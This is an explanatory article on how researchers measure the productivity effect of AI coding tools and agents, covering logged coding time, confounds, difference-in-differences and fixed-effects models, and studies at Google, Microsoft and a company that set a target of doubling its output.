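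The comparison fails when the tool changes the share of working time that the log captures. Suppose a change takes five hours of real work with or without the tool, but the captured share falls from 80% to 60% because developers now spend longer reading AI-written code without touching the keyboard. Logged time drops from four hours to three, so the tool appears to have saved 25% of the time when it saved none.

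The error can also hide a benefit. Suppose a developer used to spend 30 minutes at a colleague's desk asking how a system works, and now gets the answer from an assistant in the editor in 10 minutes. The developer has saved 20 minutes, but logged coding time may go up by 10.

### Why agents strain the measure

Coding agents will probably change the share of coding time that is recorded, because many run in a terminal or browser. Microsoft's totals for editors and browsers exclude the time an engineer spends directing an agent from a separate terminal window. At Meta, the same work may count only through Anchor-DAT, which reaches back just a few minutes. Beller and colleagues also warn that DAT is artificially low when a developer writes code in an unsupported editor and pastes it in. The same is presumably true of code pasted from a chatbot.

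Agents also save files, run tests and make commits, which researchers use as signs of human work. If a log attributes an agent's saves to the developer, recorded coding time keeps increasing while the developer is away. InSession separates developers' actions from automatic ones, which could prevent this, but only if the tools label the agent's events correctly. DAT matches each commit to the work before it, so if an agent commits to one diff while the developer is editing another, DAT could assign the developer's time to the wrong diff.

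Even with correct labels, the time a developer spends waiting for an agent is hard to classify. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), participants who switched to another task while an agent ran said they divided their attention, because the agent might finish, get stuck or need an answer at any moment. Time on the other task was therefore partly time on the agent's task.

Video can distinguish watching an agent work from being idle, which a keystroke log can't. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) used recordings of developers working with coding agents and assigned every moment to a single state, such as writing a prompt, viewing code, watching the agent work or being idle. But people have to classify the video, which would be impractical for thousands of developers over a year.

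Waiting also encourages developers to start more agents. Most participants in *ParallelPilot* (2026) ran two to four AI coding sessions at once, typically to fill time while an agent was working. Three heavy users spent 80% to 100% of their coding time this way.

When a person runs several agents, active human time can differ greatly from elapsed time. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates human time by dividing the day into 10-minute windows and counting each window in which the person typed at least one message to an agent. Each window counts only once, even if the person wrote to several agents.

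In this invented example, a developer starts agent A at 9:02 and agent B at 9:08, and sends agent A a correction at 9:31. Agent B finishes at 9:40 and agent A at 9:50.

| What someone might measure | Minutes |
|---|---|
| The developer's active time, by METR's method | 20 |
| Elapsed time from the first instruction to the last result | 48 |
| Running time of both agents added together | 80 |

Of the three figures, the developer's time is the closest to labour cost, elapsed time shows how soon the work was ready, and running time relates to the computing bill. To divide the developer's 20 minutes between the two tasks, METR splits a shared window equally, which gives 15 minutes to agent A's task and 5 to agent B's. The 20 minutes is approximate, because one short message counts as a whole window, while 20 minutes of reading between messages may not be counted.

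METR applied this method to 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff, who used Claude Code in January 2026. Six of the staff averaged between 1.05 and 1.52 main agents during the time when at least one agent was active. The seventh averaged 2.32, often had over ten terminal sessions open, and sometimes left agents to work alone for one to three hours or more.

To estimate time savings, METR asked an AI model how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI, then divided that estimate by the person's active time. The ratio was 11.6 for the heaviest user of parallel agents and between 2.1 and 6.3 for the others. Running agents in parallel raises the ratio almost automatically if each produces usable work, because every agent's results count but overlapping time counts only once. The work may also be less valuable, because people give agents jobs they would otherwise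 have skipped. METR treats the ratios as a soft upper limit on the productivity gain.

Developers in METR's earlier trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), recorded their own active time on each task. In its follow-up, METR (2026) found such records unreliable when developers ran several agents at once.

Total hours are also a poor measure of how fragmented the work has become. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) proposes tracking how often developers switch context, how long they work without interruption and how long they take to resume a task. Google's focus measure would need changes to capture this fragmentation, because it uses the tool and the type of action but not the project. A developer who switches between three agents on three unrelated projects, all in the same kind of terminal, could appear focused.

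## What can make an AI tool look more or less effective than it is?

Even a perfect record of changes and coding time can't show what would have happened without the AI tool. To estimate that, researchers compare users with non-users, or the same developers at different times. A confound is a factor, other than the tool, that differs between the groups or periods being compared and affects both tool use and output. Most of the common confounds make a tool look better than it is, but some make it look worse.

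### A tool that does nothing

In this invented example, the AI tool has no effect. Meetings and planning fill the developer's time in quiet weeks. In busy weeks, the developer codes far more and also uses the tool far more, but only because the editor is open all day.

| | Quiet week | Busy week | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use | Light | Heavy | |
| Active coding hours | 5 | 20 | +300% |
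| Changes completed | 1 | 4 | +300% |
| Changes per coding hour | 0.2 | 0.2 | None |

If a developer codes four times as long in weeks of heavy AI use, and each change takes five hours in every week, a company that compared weeks by AI use would find output 300% higher in the heavy weeks even though the developer was no faster. Comparing each developer only with themselves doesn't fix this, because the same person has both busy and quiet weeks. Adjusting for the calendar doesn't fix it either, because developers are busy in different weeks. Heilman and colleagues hold coding time constant, which works in this example but would still mislead if the busy weeks also contained easier tasks.

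### Who adopts, and when

People who choose a new tool early tend to be productive already. Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied who first tried Copilot CLI at Microsoft and found that engineers who had been opening two or more pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying it than engineers who had opened none. Comparing users with non-users would therefore overstate the tool's effect, because some of the difference between them existed before they tried it.

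Adoption also spreads through teams. Engineers had 216% higher odds of adopting the tool when more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same second-level manager already used it. If a team is about to release a product, its members may adopt the tool together just as their output rises because of the release.

A before-and-after comparison of one developer can also mislead if the project enters a new stage when the developer adopts the tool. Suppose a developer spends March and April designing a payment system and completes two changes a month. In May the developer starts writing the code, installs an AI tool to help and completes ten changes. In the comparison, the eight extra changes would all appear to come from the tool, although most came from having code to write. A tool can also look less effective than it is if a developer installs it after joining an unfamiliar project, because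 the developer will probably slow down at that point whatever the tool does.

Developers also choose which tasks to give a tool. If they save the hardest tasks for the strongest model, it will look slow and error-prone. Differences in who uses each model, and on which projects, can also skew the comparison. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compares pull requests that named two of Anthropic's models, Opus 4.8 and the higher-scoring Fable 5, over seven days in July and August 2026. The merge rate was 2.6 percentage points higher for pull requests that named Opus 4.8. Among pull requests from the same developer and project, the gap was 0.9 points and not statistically significant.

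A few prolific accounts can create a gap between pull requests with and without signs of AI use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in AI developers' open-source projects, pull requests with signs of AI use received review less often, by a median of 8.1 points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor.

### What everyone experiences at once

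Holidays, reorganisations, new models and company drives to use AI affect many developers in the same weeks. Because of the holidays, a tool launched in early January will look good compared with the last two weeks of December, and one launched in early December will look bad. A drive to use AI can also raise measured output by itself, if people work longer hours or split their changes to please management.

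Developers may already have been using AI in the "before" period. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) estimated that coding agents raised monthly commits by 36% in open-source projects with no earlier sign of AI tools. In projects that already used AI editors, the estimate was 3%, too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The second figure is the gain from adding agents to other AI tools, so a company that read it as the whole benefit of AI would greatly underestimate that benefit.

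### Effects that fade, grow or spread

A study that ends after a few weeks can overstate a tool's lasting benefit, because people try a new tool with unusual enthusiasm. Murphy-Hill and colleagues contrast their results with those of *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Kästner and colleagues, 2025), which studied Cursor in open-source projects. In that study, the rise in commits and lines of code weakened in the second month and was gone by the third.

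At Microsoft, command-line agents raised merged pull requests by an estimated 29.4% in February 2026 and 20.0% in March and April. Murphy-Hill and colleagues conclude that the effect didn't fade, since the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. But those ranges are also consistent with a substantial fade, so four months of data don't settle the question. The researchers suggest that newer tools may explain the contrast with Cursor, and that a project's average can fall as less keen developers join, even if nobody's own gain shrinks. Gains can also grow as developers learn a tool, so a short study of one that takes months to master will understate its benefit.

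Non-users can gain or lose from their colleagues' use of AI. Some Microsoft engineers reported using the time they saved to build tools and documentation for their teams, which could raise everyone's output and make the gap between users and non-users understate the tool's benefit. Extra reviewing has the opposite effect. Suppose half a team uses AI and goes from 10 changes a month to 12, while the other half drops from 10 to 9 because they now review more code. The gap between the halves is 3 changes a month, but the average developer completes only half a change more than before.

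### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences compares how much an outcome changed among adopters with how much it changed among non-adopters over the same period. These invented figures are average code changes per developer per month.

| | Before | After | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 12 | 18 | +6 |
| Non-adopters | 8 | 11 | +3 |
| Gap between groups | 4 | 7 | +3 |

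Comparing adopters with non-adopters afterwards would suggest that the tool added 7 changes, and comparing adopters with their own past would suggest 6. But the first figure includes the 4-change lead that adopters already had, and the second ignores the 3-change improvement that non-adopters made without the tool. Subtracting the lead from 7, or the improvement from 6, gives an estimated effect of 3 changes.

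This estimate depends on the parallel trends assumption, that adopters would have improved by as much as non-adopters if they hadn't adopted the tool. The estimate changes depending on whether "as much" means the same number of changes or the same percentage. Non-adopters' output grew by 37.5%. If adopters' output would have grown by the same percentage without the tool, they would have reached 16.5 changes, and the tool's effect is 1.5 changes instead of 3. Researchers often analyse the logarithm of output, which assumes equal percentage growth.

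Nobody can observe what adopters would have done without the tool, but researchers can check whether the groups moved together before adoption. They can also run a placebo test, in which they pretend adoption happened earlier and look for an effect that shouldn't exist. When Murphy-Hill and colleagues used 6 October 2025 as the false rollout date, they found a change of −1.1%, with a range from −10.6% to +8.6%. This result is reassuring about the period before the rollout, but the test can't detect something that began in January and affected only adopters, such as work on a product due to ship that spring.

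### Fixed effects

Most studies follow many people over many months, so they use a regression with fixed effects instead of a two-by-two table:

**log(changes) = developer effect + month effect + β × AI use + error**

AI use is 1 in months when the developer uses the tool and 0 otherwise. The developer effect is a separate constant for each person that accounts for whatever stays the same about them, such as skill or a habit of making small changes. The month effect is a separate constant for each month that accounts for whatever changes everyone's output by the same proportion, such as a holiday. β is the association between AI use and output after accounting for both effects. If β is 0.2, output is about 22% higher in months with AI, because the equation uses logarithms and e^0.2 is about 1.22. With two groups, two periods and one adoption date, the equation is equivalent to the double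 subtraction in the table. When people adopt at different times, the estimate of β can be biased, and researchers have developed other estimators for that case.

| Source of error | Usual effect on the estimate | Do developer effects remove it? | Do month effects remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive people adopt first | Too high | Yes, if the difference is lasting | No |
| Holidays, model releases and company drives | Either way | No | Yes, if they affect everyone equally |
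| Busy weeks | Too high | No | No |
| Adoption as coding begins | Too high | No | No |
| Early enthusiasm | Too high for the long run | No | No |
| Colleagues' use | Either way | No | No |

When developers adopt a tool at the start of a coding phase, the resulting bias is especially hard to detect. Output is flat beforehand and jumps at adoption, just as it would if the tool worked immediately. Random assignment would solve this, but experiments now have their own problems because some developers refuse to work without AI.

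### A company that tried to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling engineering productivity within twelve months by adopting AI. Productivity would be measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for unlimited use of commercial AI coding tools.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers there and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers used Cursor at first and then mainly Claude Code. Counting every pull request opened, changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. On the mandate's own measure, the factor was 2.31. Staff turnover doesn't explain the rise, because changes per developer also rose, from 22.9 to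 49.3 a month, among the 246 who were active at both times.

How much of this came from AI is much less clear. Early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues before they adopted, so the researchers compared changes in developers' productivity over time instead of productivity levels. Stricter comparisons gave smaller estimates.

| Comparison | Rise in changes per month |
|---|---|
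| Company average, early 2025 to April 2026 | 109% |
| Same developer with and without AI, with one adjustment for the period after the mandate | 42% |
| Same developer with and without AI, with an effect for each month | 22% |
| Adopters against only those who had not yet adopted, by one estimator | 14%, not significant at the 5% level |

The last three rows average over all the months with AI, including early months of light use. To capture growth, He and colleagues added a term for the number of AI-written lines each developer had accumulated by the previous month. With month effects included, output rose about 12% when a developer adopted AI, and the gain reached 46% at the level of use in April 2026. They take 46% as their main estimate and conclude that AI multiplied the company's throughput by between about 1.5 and 2.09, depending on how much of the remaining rise, which everyone shared,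 was also due to AI.

The true effect could be below the lower end of that range. Developers who complete more changes also accumulate more AI-written lines, so the added term brings back a version of the busy-weeks problem. The researchers treat it as an association. Without the term, they estimate gains of roughly 20% to 40% in the months after adoption. Heavy users gained about 200% and light users gained nothing, but the researchers sorted people by how much they used AI after adopting it, so a productive spell could have caused the heavy use.

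Some errors make the estimates too low. Of the 113 developers classed from usage logs as never having adopted AI, 36 had opened at least one pull request with the company's AI label. Reclassifying them and correcting some adoption dates raised the estimate from 42% to 51%.

A public target also gives people a reason to inflate the count. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas it would have shrunk if developers had split their work. Developers were active on about one more day a month, which accounts for at most a fifth of the gain. In the analysis that separated the mandate from each developer's adoption, output rose only about 10% after the mandate. Simple gaming is therefore unlikely, although larger changes may partly reflect wordier AI code.

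### What happened to review

The company's number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level and its number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many changes. The share of changes that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

After the mandate, changes with the AI label took about 20% longer from the first human review until they merged or closed than unlabeled changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Measured from the first commit, they took 22% longer. Authors may have used AI for more complicated work, so AI use may not have caused the delay.

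The delay was eventually no longer visible in the company-wide figures. The time within which 90% of merged changes were finished rose to nearly 66 hours in 2025, then fell in early 2026. But for changes that received written comments from a human reviewer, it was still around 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the rise. The overall figure improved because fewer changes went through this slower kind of review.

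Comparing only bug fixes could also have made AI code look faulty. Within a week of merging an AI-labelled change, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same codebase than after other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a change that added a feature. These authors were busier in general, and He and colleagues found no significant extra tendency towards fixes.

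### Why new models are hard to separate from the calendar

A month effect is a single number that combines several changes that happened while the company's output was climbing. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. All developers got access to a given model in the same month, and the logs don't record which model anyone chose. Average monthly spending on Claude Code also rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and the deadline for the target was approaching.

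To show how misleading a simple before-and-after comparison can be, He and colleagues invented a model release dated August 2025. When their analysis didn't control for month effects, the invented release appeared to raise output as much as the real ones did.

They then tested whether AI users gained more than non-users after each release. None of the three differences was statistically significant, and they were not all in the same direction. This is weak evidence that the models didn't help, because almost everyone was using AI by then. After Opus 4.6, only 36 developers had even one month without recorded AI use. The test would also miss a better model's benefit if non-users shared it, for instance through automated review.

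Researchers can separate a model's effect from seasonal effects only if some developers gain or lose access to the model while others don't. This happened on 12 June 2026, when a US export-control directive cut off access to Fable 5 three days after its release. Access returned on 1 July. Hua compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 on public GitHub projects with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. To explain the results, a seasonal effect would have to influence only the Fable 5 users, and start and stop on the same dates as their access.

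With Fable 5 available, the share of changes merged within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher, with a 95% range from −1.4 to +4.3. The design accounts well for calendar effects, but this share is a weak measure of productivity. Projects were already merging more than 90% of these developers' changes, and in a sample of 2,019 changes, developers merged 95% of their own. Hua lacked a reliable comparison group for the number of changes during the suspension, so she studied throughput using upgrades between other Claude models. Developers who switched merged 2.4% more changes a week than those who didn't, with a 95% range from −4.9% to +10.2%. Both groups were using AI, so this measures the gain from a newer model, not from AI as a whole.

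### When the comparison group changes too

Research on code review shows how much a comparison group can change a conclusion. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 code repositories before and after coding agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, as one would expect if reviewers had grown complacent about AI-written code.

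The same shift appeared among 228 control developers, who worked in repositories with no agent activity. Awan therefore attributes it to wider trends in software development. The one large change associated with agents was that pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer. Testing improved slightly, and coding effort stayed about the same.

The controls rule out the simple explanation that agents in a repository made its own reviewers careless, but AI may still have contributed to the wider trend, because developers in the control repositories may have used assistants that leave no public trace. At the company with the doubling target, AI had changed reviewing for everyone. After June 2025, 82% of pull requests there received an automated review, whether or not the author used AI that month. Month effects remove a shared change like this from the estimate, even when AI caused it.

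## What happened at Google when developers adopted an AI editing tool?

Tabachnyk and colleagues measured change throughput and active coding time among Google developers who began using Transform Code, an AI code-editing tool. They estimate that adopters completed 17.5% more changes a month than they would have without it. But each change took about as much active coding time as before, which is odd, because an editing tool would most obviously raise output by making each change quicker to write.

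### The tool

Transform Code is a feature of Google's internal editor. A developer highlights some code and types a request such as "add tests" or "fix". A Gemini model further trained on Google's own code then proposes an edit. The editor marks the additions and deletions in place, and the developer accepts or discards them. Google meant the tool for small edits rather than whole features, and the average request is 37 characters long.

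Most developers used the tool, Transform Code, lightly. *Prompting LLMs for Code Editing* (Nam, Omran and colleagues, 2025) analysed four weeks of logs from January and February 2025, just after the period the productivity study covers. The median user made 24 requests, or slightly more than one per working day. People who made at least that many frequently kept changing the code after accepting an edit. Their most common next action in the same piece of code was to delete something (33%), followed by typing (29%) and asking Transform Code again (12%).

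The productivity estimate is for a 2024 assistant, and Google's tools have changed a lot since then. According to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, the AI-generated share of new code was about a quarter in October 2024, and the company is now shifting towards agents.

### The comparison

About 36,000 developers adopted Transform Code between January and December 2024, and about 18,000 others had not by the end of the year. The data cover November 2023 to December 2024, so developers who adopted the tool in January have two months of records without it and twelve with it, while those who adopted it in December have thirteen months without it and one with it.

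The researchers adjusted for each developer's role, region, job level and time at the company, and for features of their code such as the programming language, the type of change and the usual size of their changes before adoption. These adjustments help if, say, Python programmers adopted the tool more readily and their output was growing faster anyway, but they don't account for differences in what people were working on in a particular month.

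The non-adopters also used AI. *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) reported that code completion already supplied half the characters entered at Google, excluding pasted text. The 17.5% is therefore best understood as the gain from adding Transform Code to other AI tools.

Developers have to invoke Transform Code themselves, so they adopted it gradually, and Tabachnyk and colleagues had a large group of non-adopters. The researchers could not have studied code completion in the same way. It runs automatically as people type, so developers don't choose which month to start using it, and few go without it.

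### Estimating the effect when people adopt in different months

A regression with fixed effects for developers and months can misestimate the tool's effect when adoption is staggered. It compares people who have just adopted the tool with everyone whose status hasn't changed, including people who adopted it earlier. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2025), in *Introduction to DiD with Multiple Time Periods*, explain that this is a problem because the earlier adopters' output still reflects the tool, and its effect on them may be growing or shrinking. Econometricians call comparisons with earlier adopters "forbidden comparisons", a term that *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) also uses.

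In this invented example, developers in three groups of equal size would each complete 10 changes a month without the tool. The tool adds one change in a developer's first month of using it and four in the second.

| Changes per developer | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|
| March adopters | 10 | 11 | 14 |
| April adopters | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Non-adopters | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Between March and April, the April adopters gain one change and the non-adopters gain none, so comparing them gives the correct effect of one change. But the March adopters gain three over the same month. If they are the comparison group, the tool appears to have reduced the April adopters' throughput by two changes, even though it helped everyone who used it.

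The method that Tabachnyk and colleagues used, which Callaway and Sant'Anna developed, avoids such comparisons. It calculates a separate effect for each adoption month and each later month:

**effect = adopters' change in output since the month before adoption − non-adopters' change in output over the same period**

For the March adopters, the effect is 1 in March and 4 in April. For the April adopters, it is 1 in April. To combine these effects into one number, Callaway and Sant'Anna recommend averaging over time within each group of adopters, then averaging across groups, weighting each group by its size. This gives 2.5 for the March adopters and 1 for the April adopters, or 1.75 overall. An ordinary regression with developer and month effects would give 1 for the same table, because it would put no weight on the March adopters' effect of 4 in April.

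At Google the gain shrank over time, which would reverse the direction of the error, because falling output among earlier adopters would make new adopters' gains look larger than they were. The choice of method doesn't seem to have mattered much, since Tabachnyk and colleagues got a roughly similar estimate from a fixed-effects model.

The method also treats adoption as permanent, so a developer who tries Transform Code once in February and never uses it again counts as an adopter for the rest of the year. The estimate therefore combines regular users with people who stopped using the tool, and regular users may have gained more than the average.

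### The results

| Measure | Estimated effect of adoption | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per developer per month | +17.5% | 15.9% to 19.0% |
| Mean length of a search session | −3.6% | −3.9% to −3.2% |
| Active coding time per change, allowing for the size of the change | No significant effect | – |

The intervals are narrow because the sample is so large. They cover chance variation, but not the possibility that adopters were doing different work.

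The rise in throughput was largest in the first two months and smaller, though still positive, after that. Tabachnyk and colleagues suggest that the excitement of a new tool may explain the early peak. The shape of the decline is somewhat uncertain because the mix of developers changes over time. All adopters contribute data to the first month after adoption, but only those who started in January can contribute to the twelfth.

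*Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (Callaway and Sant'Anna, 2018) shows that an average like this can rise even when every group's benefit shrinks over time. In its example, the earliest adopters benefit most and are the only ones left in the later months. If Google's earliest adopters also had the most to gain, the true decline was steeper than the reported one, but it was gentler if they had less to gain, perhaps because the tool was worse in early 2024. Following only the developers with at least six months of data after adoption would show which is true.

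### More changes at the same time per change

If adopters completed 17.5% more changes and each change took as long as before, they must have spent about 17.5% more time coding. A developer who used to code for 40 hours a month would now code for 47. The increase in coding time is an inference from the two results, since Tabachnyk and colleagues don't report total coding time.

If the tool had only made coding faster and hours had stayed the same, active coding time per change would have fallen by about 15%. A study of 54,000 developers should have detected a fall that large, and there was some reason to expect one. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) estimated from a randomised trial at Google that three AI features, one of them much like Transform Code, made engineers about 21% faster on a set task, though with a wide margin of error.

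The inference could still be wrong, because the coding-time result is adjusted for the size of each change. Suppose a developer used to complete 10 changes of 100 lines, at four hours each, and now completes 12.5 changes of 80 lines, at 3.2 hours each. The developer still writes 1,000 lines in 40 hours. Throughput has risen by 25%, but coding time per 100 lines is still four hours, so the size adjustment removes the fall in time per change. The tool would have changed only how the developer divides the work.

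Tabachnyk and colleagues found broadly similar gains across changes of different sizes. This makes it less likely that the gains came mainly from developers splitting their work into smaller changes, which would produce more small changes and fewer large ones.

Averaging across developers could also hide a saving in time per change. For example, one developer might complete 10 changes at 4 hours each and another 2 changes at 8 hours each. With the tool, the fast developer needs only 3.2 hours per change and completes 12.5, while the slow one needs 8.8 hours and still completes 2. The average of their hours per change is 6 both before and after, but together they complete 21% more changes with only 3% more coding time. Whether this happened at Google depends on how the researchers averaged across developers and whether the tool slowed some people down.

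The tool may also have saved a little time per change, but the saving was hidden because developers spent longer coding. Heilman and colleagues found that pull requests at Microsoft rose less than proportionally with coding time. If the same is true at Google, developers who simply code more should need somewhat more time per change, so an unchanged time per change would mean that the tool had offset the increase.

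### Where the extra coding time could have come from

Shorter search sessions saved far too little time to explain the seven extra hours a month that adopters may have spent coding. Developers who can ask for an edit in plain English have less need to look up how a function works, and search sessions did get 3.6% shorter. But to save seven hours that way, a developer would have to spend about 194 hours a month searching, which is more than a full working month.

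The measure covers only the average length of searches, so their number might also have fallen. The available evidence doesn't suggest a large fall. *10 Years Later* (Stolee, Welp and colleagues, 2025) reports that searches in Google's internal code search tool stayed at an average of about seven per user per working day from January 2022 to mid-2024. The data end halfway through the adoption year, combine adopters with non-adopters and leave out searches of other sources, such as documentation, so a modest fall among adopters could have gone unnoticed.

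Transform Code may also have encouraged people to do more or harder work. A developer who always put off writing tests may start writing them when a two-word request produces a first draft. Some of the time saved on each change could go into improving that change, which would leave coding time per change unchanged. Adjusting for size wouldn't account for this, because a difficult change can be short. The extra coding hours would then have replaced time spent in meetings, planning or reviewing. Open-source maintainers with free access to Copilot similarly shifted their activity towards coding.

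For this explanation to hold, a tool that people used about once a day must have had a large effect. For a developer who normally completes 10 changes a month, a gain of 17.5% is 1.75 more. At the median of 24 requests in four weeks, that is one additional finished change for every 14 requests, most of them only a few words long. Tabachnyk and colleagues report higher average use for the improved tool, at 11 requests a week, but that is still one additional change for every 25 requests.

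The remaining explanation is that people adopted Transform Code when they were about to write more code anyway. This would produce the observed increase in changes and coding hours, with no reduction in coding time per change. It is also plausible because Transform Code works on code selected in the editor, so a developer busy with design work has little opportunity to try it.

### How much could timing explain?

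Callaway and Sant'Anna explain that the parallel trends assumption behind difference-in-differences can hold even when people adopt a tool because they expect it to help them. It can fail when they adopt because of how their output was about to change without it. In *Selection and parallel trends*, Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022) prove more generally that if adoption could depend on anything, the assumption is guaranteed to hold only if nobody's output would have varied over time without the tool, apart from shifts that affect everyone equally. Developers' monthly output varies a great deal, so the Google estimate depends on ruling out certain reasons for adopting.

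Labour economists met the same problem when studying job training. *Causal Inference under Dynamic Selection and Latent Heterogeneity* (2026) recounts that people's earnings often fall just before they enrol. Some people's earnings would have recovered without training, but in a simple comparison the whole recovery is counted as an effect of the course.

A month of planning is a developer's equivalent of that fall in earnings. Suppose a developer usually completes 10 changes a month, drops to 6 while planning, adopts a tool that has no effect, completes 14 the next month and then returns to 10. Because the method compares each later month with the month before adoption, it would show a gain of 8 changes at first and 4 in every month after that. This matches the pattern at Google, where the gain was largest early on and then settled at a lower but still positive level.

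The best evidence against this account comes from the months before adoption. A widespread dip in output should have shown up then, but Tabachnyk and colleagues found no significant difference between adopters and non-adopters in any of those months. The gain also lasted for months after adoption. If people had adopted the tool during busy spells that followed ordinary months, the gain should have vanished when those spells ended. The researchers also argue that this persistence points to a real shift in productivity.

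Timing alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, unless many developers adopted the tool at the start of a lasting change, such as a move to a team that writes more code. Part of the 17.5% is probably a real effect of the tool, but it's hard to say how much. Tabachnyk and colleagues note that whether developers were planning or actively coding could have influenced when they adopted the tool, and they accept that they can't guarantee the exact size of the effect.

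The researchers also repeated the analysis without developers whose active coding time had changed greatly, and found an effect of roughly similar size. This makes it unlikely that the result came from people who went from almost no coding to coding all day, but it is weaker evidence against moderate increases. An average increase from 40 hours a month to 47 would be enough to account for the extra code changes, and many developers with such increases would remain in the sample if the researchers removed only extreme cases.

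Another check excluded developers who had adopted other AI tools before Transform Code, and the results were similar. But someone who starts using one new AI tool may well try others in the same month or soon afterwards. Those developers would still be in the sample, and the estimated effect of Transform Code would include the effects of their other tools.

The people who did the study also built the tool. All ten authors worked at Google at the time, and the paper is mainly an account of how they improved Transform Code and code completion. They could use logs that outsiders couldn't, but they also had an interest in a good result. Paradis and colleagues, some of whom worked on the same tools, acknowledge that they could not fully eliminate the risk of bias from their own trial. Outside researchers can't easily repeat either study, because Google doesn't offer these tools to the public.

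Google may already have the data for a stronger test. Tabachnyk and colleagues note that long experiments have a drawback, because some developers would have to go without the tool. But they also ran a month-long experiment in which a random group of more than 10,000 developers saw a floating button for Transform Code whenever they selected some code. An equally large group didn't see the button but could still open the tool through the menu or the shortcut. The button increased the number of developers who used the tool at all by 64%.

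Because developers were randomly assigned to see the button or not, both groups should have had the same mix of planning and coding. If Transform Code raises throughput, the group with the button should have completed slightly more changes. Tabachnyk and colleagues report the button's effect on use of the tool, but not on throughput. A difference in throughput might be hard to detect within a month, since many developers would have used or ignored the tool regardless of the button.

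## Do Microsoft developers finish more changes per hour of coding?

At Google, developers who adopted an AI editing tool completed more changes but spent about the same coding time on each one, which suggests that they coded for longer. At Microsoft, Heilman and colleagues compared weeks in which the same engineer spent about the same amount of time coding. They estimate that engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in their weeks of heaviest GitHub Copilot use than in weeks without it. If that estimate is right, each pull request took about 29% less coding time (1 ÷ 1.405 = 0.71). Some gain is likely, but 40.5% is probably too high, because two weeks with equal hours in the editor can involve very different work.

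A second Microsoft study, by Murphy-Hill and colleagues, estimates that command-line agents raised the number of merged pull requests by 24% in early 2026. It doesn't measure coding time, so it can't show whether engineers merged more per hour or coded for longer.

### The model

Heilman and colleagues used 43 weeks of records from 2025 for 16,223 engineers in Microsoft's Cloud+AI organisation. The simplest way to compare their weeks, dividing pull requests by coding hours, would be misleading because pull requests rise less than proportionally with hours, so the rate falls in long weeks whatever the tool does. Suppose an engineer completes 3 pull requests in a 10-hour week and 5 in a 20-hour week, so the rate drops from 0.30 an hour to 0.25. If the engineer also uses Copilot more in the long week, a tool with no effect would seem to make the engineer 17% less productive. The rate is also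 undefined in weeks with no coding and varies widely in weeks with very little.

Heilman and colleagues instead predict the number of pull requests and treat coding time as one of the predictors:

**log(expected pull requests) = β₁ × coding time + β₂ × browser time + β₃ × low use + β₄ × moderate use + β₅ × high use + week effect + engineer effect**

- Expected pull requests is the average number the model predicts for one engineer in one week.
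- Coding time and browser time are that week's active hours, which stand for how much development work the engineer did.
- Low, moderate and high use are each 1 or 0. The researchers sorted the weeks with any Copilot use into three groups by the number of interactions. In a week without Copilot, all three terms are 0.
- The week and engineer effects are fixed effects, so the model compares each engineer with themselves after allowing for events such as holidays.

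The researchers fit the equation with a form of Poisson regression, a standard method for counts. Many weeks have no pull requests, and zero has no logarithm, so an ordinary regression on log(pull requests) would have to drop those weeks or add an arbitrary number to the counts. Poisson regression takes the logarithm of the expected count, which is above zero even when the actual count is zero. The equation has to describe the average count correctly, but the counts don't need to follow a Poisson distribution exactly.

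| Copilot use in the week | Pull requests, compared with weeks without Copilot | An engineer who would otherwise complete 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | +21% | 2.4 |
| Moderate | +39% | 2.8 |
| High | +41% | 2.8 |

The model has a separate term for each level of Copilot use, so the estimated gain doesn't have to follow a fixed curve as use rises, as it would with a single term for the number of interactions. Half the gain appears at low use, and going from moderate to high use adds almost nothing. Heilman and colleagues consider this flattening more consistent with a real effect than with a mechanical link between busy weeks and Copilot use.

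The same shape could arise if weeks without Copilot are unusual. An engineer who normally uses Copilot but doesn't use it for a week may have spent that week tracing a fault through unfamiliar code. Microsoft's logs count that as coding, so the model treats it like a week spent writing new code. Such a week would have few pull requests even if Copilot had no effect, which would help explain why light use goes with 21% more pull requests. Comparing high use with low use avoids the weeks without Copilot, and the difference is then only 16% (1.405 ÷ 1.21 = 1.16). That figure omits any benefit from light use, so it isn't an estimate of Copilot's whole effect.

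### Seven checks

Heilman and colleagues ran seven checks on other explanations for the result.

| Concern | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers are keener on AI in some weeks | Replaced Copilot use with use of AI in office software | No rise in pull requests with use |
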